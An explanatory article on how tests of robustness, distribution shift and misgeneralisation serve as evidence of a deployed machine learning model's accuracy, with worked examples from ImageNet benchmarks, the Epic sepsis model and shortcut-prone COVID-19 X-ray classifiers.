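# Testing robustness, drift and misgeneralisation as evidence that a deployed machine learning model is accurate

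## What accuracy, robustness and drift mean for a deployed model

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its rule for turning inputs into outputs from examples instead of getting it from a programmer. Hospitals use such models to flag patients who may be developing sepsis, and banks use them to spot fraudulent payments. Developers usually hold back part of their data, run the finished model on it, and compare the outputs with the correct answers, or labels, to get a test score. The people who rely on the model need to know its deployed accuracy, which is how well it performs over a stated period on the inputs it receives in use. Those inputs arrive later than the test data, often from other places and other people, and most have no labels yet.

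Researchers have devised many tests to bridge this gap. They use all of them to infer deployed accuracy from a score on a sample of cases. Accuracy here means how well a system performs its intended task, on whatever metric suits that task. Most of the worked examples below use the share of correct answers because it makes the arithmetic easiest.

### What a test score estimates

Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for its correct answer and $f(x)$ for the model's output. A population of cases then corresponds to a probability distribution $p(x,y)$, which gives the frequency of each input together with each answer. The model's expected accuracy over that population is

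$$A(p) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x)=y]$$

where the last term equals 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Both the model and the population enter the formula, so a model has no accuracy by itself. If $p$ changes, $A$ can change while $f$ stays exactly as it was.

A test set gives an estimate of $A$ for the population from which its cases were drawn. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger unseen population, which allows the use of standard sampling statistics. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1000}$, or about 0.95 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 88.1% to 91.9%. If we drew many test sets of this size from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of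 the intervals would contain the true value.

Even for that population, the interval can be too narrow. Test cases often come in related groups, such as several scans of one patient, and 1,000 related cases hold less information than 1,000 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found a true standard error about three times the naive one. Tripling the standard error here would widen the interval to roughly 84% to 96%. The standard formula is also unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test results with known true accuracies and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 cases. For a model that gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that its accuracy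 is certain. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works better near 0% and 100%. It gives about 84% to 100% for the 20 cases and barely changes the interval for the 1,000.

The meaning of an accuracy figure also depends on which population the evaluator has in mind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider uncertainty intervals because they account for chance in which questions ended up in the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

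Deployed accuracy is a third quantity, since nothing guarantees that users will send "similar questions". Medicine has the best records of how large this extra uncertainty can be. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting death among hospital patients with COVID-19, which researchers checked on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. They measured its c-statistic, which is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The pooled value was 0.77, but the range to expect in a new group of patients was 0.63 to 0.87, or from mediocre to very good. The paper calls a single outside validation "only a snapshot", because a confidence interval from one hospital does not measure that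 spread, however large the sample.

### One model, two mixes of patients

A small invented example shows how a score can move while the model stands still. A diagnostic model is right for 95% of patients in group A and 70% of patients in group B. At the hospital that tested it, 80% of patients belong to group A, so it scores

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 90\%$$

A second hospital has equal numbers from each group, so the same model's accuracy there is $0.5 \times 95\% + 0.5 \times 70\% = 82.5\%$. The performance drop, meaning accuracy on the original test data minus accuracy on the shifted data, is 7.5 points, and the new accuracy is far below the interval of 88.1% to 91.9%. That interval was calculated correctly, but it applied to the first hospital's patients.

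Clinical researchers call this a difference in case mix. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (2016) explains that it can alter a model's performance even when each predictor has the same effect on risk everywhere. Researchers developed the Wells score, a checklist for blood clots in the leg, using data from outpatients whom doctors had already referred to a hospital. The score does not rule out clots adequately among patients in general practice.

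If the accuracy within each group is known, it can be used to predict the new total from the new mix. But the group figures are less certain than the total. A test set of 1,000 with the 80/20 mix contains only 200 patients from group B, and 140 correct answers out of 200 give an interval of about 64% to 76%.

The total can also conceal a change. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a formula that splits a change in performance in two. Rewritten for accuracy, with $a_0(x)$ and $a_1(x)$ for the model's old and new accuracy on inputs of type $x$, and $E_0$ and $E_1$ for averages over the old and new mix of inputs, it is

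$$A_1 - A_0 = \big(E_1[a_0] - E_0[a_0]\big) + E_1[a_1 - a_0]$$

The bracket is the effect of the new mix, and the last term is the effect of new accuracy on the same kinds of input. The fall from 90% to 82.5% comes entirely from the bracket. Now suppose instead that group A grows to 90% of patients while accuracy on group B falls from 70% to 50%. The new mix adds 2.5 points and the decline in group B subtracts 2, so total accuracy is 90.5%. A manager who watched only the total would see a slight improvement. Singh and colleagues built their method for such cases, and it searches for any sizeable subgroup whose performance has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance.

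### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it now receives. In the notation above, $p(x,y)$ has changed. Three kinds of shift have their own names, but writers have used these names loosely. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder et al., 2012) identifies one paper whose definition of covariate shift contradicted nearly all the others.

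In a **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, $P(y|x)$, stays the same. The two hospitals above fit this definition if patients with the same records have the same chance of disease in both. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a city hospital that buys rural medical practices and begins to admit their patients.

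In a **label shift**, outcomes become more or less common, so $P(y)$ changes, but the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $P(x|y)$, stays the same. During influenza season, for example, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms. Suppose 80% of people with flu have a fever and 10% of the others do. When 5% of patients have flu, about 30% of those with a fever have it. When 30% of patients have flu, about 77% of those with a fever do. The best guess for a patient with a fever therefore changes from "no flu" to "flu". A model trained on summer data will underestimate the risk of flu in winter.

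Because of this flip, Moreno-Torres and colleagues base the definitions on the direction of cause and effect. They use the term covariate shift for problems where the inputs determine the answer, as a customer's behaviour determines whether a payment is fraud, and label shift for problems where the answer produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms.

**Concept drift** occurs when the right answer for a given input changes over time, beyond what a change in the frequency of outcomes would explain. Finlayson and colleagues mention the introduction of more sensitive blood tests for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. The older tests detected only fairly large amounts and the newer ones detect much smaller amounts, so "troponin detected" in a patient's record now means something different. A model trained on old records cannot account for this change.

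A change in the mix of inputs is hard to distinguish from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes when the new inputs have no counterpart in the old data. If a hospital for adults opens a children's ward, the old data contain no children, so there is no earlier relation between their symptoms and disease to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this situation, and proposes a replacement. The formula for splitting a performance change has the same problem, because $a_0(x)$ has no value for an input that never occurred in the old data.

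### Robustness of what, and to what

Robustness is the extent to which a system maintains its accuracy when inputs or conditions change in a stated way. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't fix a threshold. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a study of the Act, argues that nobody can test a claim of robustness until it specifies "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

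"Of what" means which kind of performance must hold. The choice of metric can change whether a model counts as robust. Van Calster and colleagues report results for EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death in hospital after heart surgery, on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its c-statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. But its predicted average mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6% over the period, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The model therefore remained robust for a surgeon deciding whom to see first, even though by the end it predicted nearly three times the actual average risk, which would mislead a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

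"To what" means which change the system must withstand, and how much of it. Deliberate manipulation of images matters for a self-driving car, as Tamponi and colleagues note, and may be irrelevant to an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus spreads. The claim also needs a tolerance. For the two-group model, a testable claim would be that at least 85% of answers stay correct under any change in the mix of patients that leaves group A with at least 60% of them. That claim is true if the figures of 95% and 70% hold. It does not cover a new scanner or a change in the disease. Robustness does not imply good accuracy, since a model that scores 60% on every group in every hospital is perfectly robust to changes in the mix.

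### A changed world, a changed model or a wrong rule

A deployed model may perform poorly because conditions have changed since training, because it is not robust, or because it learned the wrong pattern in the first place. The performance figures can look similar in all three cases.

In a much-cited example of drift, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off Epic Systems' sepsis model in April 2020 after nurses complained of too many alerts. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee responsible, attribute the problem to COVID-19, which changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9%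 to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. These figures show that the model's outputs changed, but not that its accuracy fell, which Wong and colleagues did not measure. They point out that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Concept drift and covariate shift probably both contributed, but alert counts alone cannot separate their effects.

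The model can also change while the world stays the same. A supplier may replace it with a newer version, or someone may edit its standing instructions or a software tool it calls. Earlier test scores were then measured on a different system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence, and that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold when any component changes.

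Misgeneralisation, in which a model performs competently while following a rule other than the intended one, is harder to notice because neither the world nor the model has to change. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-ray images with a c-statistic of 0.78 on its test set. When researchers compared fracture cases with non-fracture cases matched for age, sex, weight relative to height, recent falls and pain, the c-statistic dropped to 0.67. That drop alone is not a concern, because age and recent falls are legitimate clues to a fracture. But when the matching also covered hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, the c-statistic dropped to 0.52, little better than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill had come from how the hospital handled patients it already suspected of having a fracture.

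Such a model may keep scoring 0.78 for as long as the hospital keeps the same scanners and routines. A model that has learned a wrong rule can therefore still be accurate in deployment, but its accuracy depends on a circumstance nobody intended to rely on.

### Three questions for every test

A test result becomes evidence about deployed accuracy only through some link between the two. Three questions bring the link into the open:

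1. What does the test measure?
2. Which assumption connects that measurement to deployed accuracy?
3. What could make a system pass while its accuracy is poor?

The terms accuracy, robustness and drift sum up standard concerns in the science of measurement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the term "predictive validity" for whether a score predicts performance in real use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, has evaluators explain how measured performance relates to real-world performance, and how much shortcuts and confounding factors might influence the scores.

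The ordinary test on held-back data measures a model's performance on a sample from the developers' own source. Treating the result as evidence of accuracy in deployment assumes that deployed cases come from the same distribution and that the model has not changed. A model can pass and still do badly in use if the new hospital has more patients from group B, or if the training and test data share the same telltale scanner.

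The count of sepsis alerts is weaker evidence of accuracy. It uses no labels, so it bears on accuracy only if a change in the number of alerts goes with a change in correctness. A model could raise the same number of alerts every day but for the wrong patients. The count can also mislead when a ward fills with sicker patients and a sound model rightly raises more alerts. Drift detectors, which compare recent data with reference data, have the same weakness whenever they work without labels.

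## Tests on data unlike the training data

Evaluators who have correct answers can avoid this weakness by counting a model's mistakes directly. If they expect deployed inputs to differ from the original test data, they can make or collect a second test set that also differs, and score the model on both. Choosing how the second set should differ is hard. If evaluators damage existing test images, they know exactly what has changed, but the images may not resemble any the model will receive in use. Testing the model at a new hospital provides realistic data, but evaluators can't easily tell how it differs from the original data.

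### Damaging the test images on purpose

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories, and it was a leading test of image classifiers for most of the 2010s. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used code to corrupt its test images, creating a new test set called ImageNet-C. The code applies 15 types of corruption, including random noise, motion blur, fog and heavy JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. A photograph of a toucan still shows a toucan after the code adds fog, so the copies keep the original labels.

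The evaluator then runs a model $f$ that has not trained on these corruptions and records its error rate $E^f_{s,c}$ for each corruption $c$ at each severity $s$. Some corruptions hide more of the picture than others. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network for images:

$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

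The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, and is 100% for AlexNet by definition. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7%, so it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet on damaged images. On clean images it made only 55% as many (23.9% against 43.5%), so it lost part of its advantage on damaged images. A second measure, the relative corruption error, replaces each error rate in the formula with its increase over the clean error rate. By that measure Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet, which means that the newer networks did better on damaged images mainly because they did better on all images.

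ImageNet-C represents only a covariate shift in image quality, because the objects and the photographers' habits stay the same. Its score also doesn't estimate accuracy in any particular place. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an average that weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but their score weights all 15 equally, including snow, which a warehouse camera won't record. The weights matter because ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on images with altered brightness and 89% as many on images blurred as if by frosted glass. An engineer who knows which corruptions the warehouse camera produces would do better to reweight the raw error rates to match.

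In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that success on artificially damaged images often carried over little or not at all to new, undamaged photographs. A good result on ImageNet-C is therefore decent evidence that a model can handle noise and blur, but weak evidence that it can handle a change in what people photograph.

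### Collecting new data

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to build a new test set with no shift from the original. They followed the original procedure for collecting ImageNet test images as closely as they could and called the result ImageNetV2. They took new photographs from a similar upload period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied the originals. Paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidate images and picked the ones that showed a given category. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it became its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues then drew ten images per category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images, and removed mislabelled images by hand.

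Accuracy, here the share of correct answers, fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. The best model, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance cannot explain the drop, since 10,000 images give a margin of about one point either way. Newer models gained slightly more on the new images than on the old ones, about 1.1 points for every point on the original test. They should have gained less if years of competition had tuned models to the particular images in the old test set. Recht and colleagues concede that this check would miss a loss of accuracy that affected every model equally, but they think it more likely that the new images were slightly harder.

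Their follow-up experiment supports that explanation. They drew two more correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs, this time using images that more workers had picked. Average accuracy was only 3.2 points below the original on images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points above it on the images that workers picked most often. The choice of which correctly labelled photographs to keep therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, so the drop depends on how the researchers filtered the images as well as on the models. But the harder images seem to be harder for models in particular. Taori and colleagues cite later experiments in which people did about equally well on the original test set and the harder new one.

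*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets with larger shifts, of the kind that occur in real applications. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes three of them. The first contains satellite images, with training data from 2002 to 2013 and test data from 2016 to 2018. The second contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with test images from locations absent from the training data. The third, Camelyon17, contains images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and may stain and scan its samples differently. In each case evaluators compare a score on held-back data from the training conditions with a score on the new data. For the satellite images they report accuracy in the worst region of the world, because an average across regions could look good even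 if results in Africa were much poorer than in Europe.

### Why a small drop is not high accuracy

Evaluators often summarise such a test by the performance drop, which measures how much the original score overstates performance on the shifted data. A buyer can't choose between models by the drop alone. If model A falls from 90% to 75% and model B falls from 80% to 72%, B has the smaller drop, but A still gets more answers right on the shifted data.

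Taori and colleagues make a related point about research on robustness. A new training method may raise accuracy on shifted data only because it raises accuracy everywhere. They therefore define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the original data, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted data, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. To find $\beta$, they fit a line through the results of many models that had no special training for robustness. Recht and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 was roughly $1.11 \times \text{acc}_1 - 20.2$ in percentage points. Applying it to A and B for illustration (A's 90% is beyond the range of the models they tested) gives these results:

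| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Shifted accuracy | 75% | 72% |
| Performance drop | 15 points | 8 points |
| Shifted accuracy expected from the line | 79.7% | 68.6% |
| Effective robustness | −4.7 points | +3.4 points |

B now does better on two measures of robustness but is still less accurate. This happens with real models too. In one of Taori and colleagues' tests, a model had to correctly classify the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Models trained on images with tiny distortions designed to fool them had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 models with this training were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the same models without it. The training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that they looked robust compared with other models of similar ordinary accuracy.

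Researchers can use effective robustness to tell whether a training method does anything beyond raising ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5 points. For someone deploying a model, accuracy on the shifted data is more useful than effective robustness.

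### When the original score predicts the shifted one

The definition of effective robustness works only if ordinary models fall near a common line. Miller and colleagues tested how often they do, using more than 3,000 models. They trained many kinds of model on the same data, varied the size of the training set and the length of training, and plotted each model's original accuracy against its shifted accuracy. For ImageNetV2, a straight line fitted 219 models with an $R^2$ of 0.996, where 1 would mean that every point lies exactly on the line. For the satellite images, the $R^2$ was 0.984. Shifted accuracy was still lower than original accuracy, but by a predictable amount.

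The lines fit best after a change of scale, and Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why. Suppose each image has a difficulty $\tau$, which follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A classifier with skill $s$ gets the image right with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Averaging over all the images gives an accuracy of

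$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse of $\Phi$ to a model's score gives a linear function of its skill. The same holds for a second test set with a different $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so plotting the transformed scores on one test set against those on the other also gives a straight line. Harder images lower every model's score but don't change the ranking. The argument depends on the same kind of skill determining scores on both test sets. It fails if something that raises scores on the old data lowers them on the new data.

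Camelyon17 appears to be such a case, or at least one where the original score doesn't measure the skill that matters. Among models with 95% accuracy on tissue from the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Some artificial corruptions also break the pattern. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to small photographs, $R^2$ was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the photographs, so knowing that a corruption is random noise isn't enough to predict whether the pattern will hold.

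On many benchmarks, models that score better on the original data also score better on the shifted data. Since 2025 there has been a more basic dispute about whether these benchmarks contain the right shifts. Models often learn a spurious correlation, meaning a clue that goes with the right answer in the training data but need not do so elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, which takes any animal on grass for a cow. Such models would be expected to fail on shifted data, but on many of these benchmarks the models with no special protection against spurious correlations do best. That does not establish that spurious correlations do little harm in practice, because the benchmarks may lack the shifts that would reveal the harm.

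Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, conclude the opposite, that most of these benchmarks don't change the spurious correlations in a way that lowers the accuracy of models relying on them. If the shifted photographs still show cows on grass, a model that relies on grass will pass. Salaudeen et al., in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, argue that a suitable test must reverse the misleading correlation or weaken it sufficiently. They also argue that a test that reverses it will not show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data, which would make such a correlation a warning sign about the benchmark.

 

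As with the two groups of patients, a total can hide what happens in the smaller group. Suppose that 80% of the cows in a shifted test set stand in meadows and 20% on beaches. One model gets 90% of the meadow cows and 60% of the beach cows right, for a total of 84%. Another relies more heavily on grass and gets 96% and 45% right, for a total of 85.8%. The second model would also do better on the original meadow photographs, so accuracy on the original and shifted test sets rises together even though accuracy on beaches falls. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method that searches for such groups and found them in widely used benchmarks. A search through thousands of images will turn up some reversals by chance, so the finding is persuasive only to the extent that the images in each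 group have something recognisable in common, as the paper reports they do.

Whether a benchmark is badly specified depends on its intended use. If next year's satellite images differ from this year's in the way the benchmark's did, the linear relation between scores on the original and shifted data is useful, because the buyer can pick the model with the best original score. It doesn't help a buyer whose new site breaks a correlation that the benchmark left intact. The next section covers tests for models that rely on such correlations.

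### Taking the model to a new hospital

A hospital can test the model on its own patients instead of guessing which benchmark it resembles. Medical researchers call this external validation. They run the finished model on records from a site that did not supply its training data, find out which patients developed the disease, and compare that with the model's predictions.

The Epic sepsis model is the best-known case of a model that performed worse on data unlike its training data. Epic developed the first version with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. (AUROC is another name for the c-statistic when the outcome is yes or no.) *External Validation of a Widely Implemented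 Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 University of Michigan patients with 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The university's hospital switched the model off in 2020 because of a surge in alerts.

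The share of correct answers would have been a poor metric here. If an alert counts as a prediction of sepsis, the model was right for about 80% of stays. A program that never raised an alert would have been right for 93%.

The fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 reflects both a change of hospital and a change in what counts as a correct answer, and the published figures don't separate the two. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and discarded scores from after treatment had begun. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically useful one. The Michigan figure is still the relevant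 one for a doctor who wants a warning before treatment starts.

These results describe the original version. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses a different type of model and which hospitals can tune on local data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it outperformed the old version at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. However, all four systems had tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs without local tuning. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient had no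 blood count yet, which excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals and scored it in two ways. The usual method counts each patient once, using the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86. The other method checked every hour whether the recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and gave an AUROC of 0.62. The share of alerts that were correct was 14.5% with the first method and 4% with the second. The second result is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act on an alert.

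### What a pass proves

A model that passes one of these tests is accurate under the shifts in the test data, by the measure the evaluators chose. Extending the result to other shifts requires assuming that the new conditions resemble those tested. Evaluators could support this assumption statistically if they sampled hospitals or types of data corruption at random from all those the model will encounter, but in practice they use the ones available to them.

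The first Epic model shows how poorly results from some sites can carry over to others. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined results from 11 sites. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, entirely below the range Epic had reported from three sites of its own. The average was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70. Five of the 11 sites fell outside that interval, because it estimates the average across sites rather than the range to expect at a new site.

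The second version of the sepsis model has a better record, but a fifth health system still can't assume it would get the same results as the first four. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of cases, even though the model had passed validation at both places.

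## Testing whether a model learned the intended rule

A model can do well on new data for the wrong reason. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, which reached an AUROC of 0.931 on held-back images from the same two. Ranking those images using only the average pneumonia rate of the system each one came from gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network could therefore have achieved much of its score by identifying which system an image came from. On images from a third system, its AUROC was 0.815. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a rule that relies on a spurious correlation, such as this one between hospital system and pneumonia.

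### Why a test score cannot separate two rules

Let $f$ be the intended rule and $g$ a shortcut. Accuracy depends only on the outputs for inputs that occur in the test population $p$. If $f$ and $g$ agree on all of those inputs, their accuracy is identical, and a larger test set from the same population won't help. If they disagree on a few, their accuracies can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree:

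$$|A_f(p) - A_g(p)| \le P_p\big(f(x) \neq g(x)\big)$$

Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows a cow somewhere other than on grass. If a model that recognises cows and a model that recognises grass agree on all the other photographs, they differ in accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A test with 1,000 photographs can't detect a difference that small.

To tell which rule a model learned, testers look for a feature that coincides with the right answer in the training data, then build cases where it doesn't. For example, they can collect photographs of cows on beaches or edit the backgrounds of existing photographs. A model might fail on these only because unusual pictures confuse it, so testers also need a separate measure of competence, such as its score on equally unusual pictures in which the feature still agrees with the answer. A model that gets 95% of those right but only 20% of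 the beach cows is competent but follows the wrong rule, while one that gets 40% of both right is weak on unusual pictures in general.

The wrong rule's effect on deployed accuracy depends on the mix of cases, as with the two groups of patients. If a model scores 95% on test cases where the feature matches the correct answer and 20% on those where it doesn't, its deployed accuracy is about 94% when 1% of deployed cases are mismatched and 72.5% when 30% are. This assumes that the test cases are about as hard as the deployed cases they represent.

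### X-ray models that recognised the data source

In 2020, many research groups reported models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. To examine what such models had learned, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a typical network on the kind of data that the published studies had used. Their 408 images of patients with COVID-19 came from a collection of journal figures and other online images, and their 112,120 images of patients without it came from a single US hospital. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the answer perfectly.

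DeGrave and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.992 on held-back images from the training sources. On images from the Valencia region of Spain it was 0.76, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing. They had expected fewer shortcuts in the Spanish data, because the positive and negative images came from the same region. But a model trained on the Spanish images generalised no better, with an AUROC of 0.995 on Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset.

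The drop could have occurred even if the model had learned the intended rule. Journals may prefer to print X-rays with obvious signs of disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive in a patient whose lungs look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Spanish images so that only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 counted as positive. The drop persisted after this change, and also when they used simpler models.

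The researchers then looked for shortcuts with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that show which side of the body is which. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one in two. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised the output by more. The estimate for the positive image fell only to about 99%, so the marker wasn't the model's only evidence.

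External validation can't rule out a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. In both datasets, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it, so part of the 0.76 may also come from a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the model's performance. They measured the half of that performance that disappeared, but not how much of the remainder came from shortcuts that both datasets share. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital supply both positive and negative cases, so that identifying the hospital would not reveal the diagnosis.

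### Equal test scores, different rules

Models trained on the COVID-19 data did better by learning a shortcut. In other cases, several rules fit the data equally well, and which one a model learns depends on chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data. This is a problem when those models behave differently elsewhere.

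Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only this difference. For illustration, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$. Both fit the early data equally well. But in the standard epidemic model the share of people infected at the peak is

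$$1 - \frac{1 + \ln(\beta D)}{\beta D}$$

which is about 30% for the first pair and under 5% for the second.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in neural networks. They trained the ResNet-50 image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They tested the 50 models on the most heavily corrupted images from ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

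| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' accuracy varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and the range within two standard deviations of the average on pixelated images was about 15% to 25%. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do best on corrupted ones. This is compatible with the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found between original and shifted accuracy, because their models had a wide range of original scores. When models have almost the same original score, the small differences between those scores can predict little about shifted accuracy.

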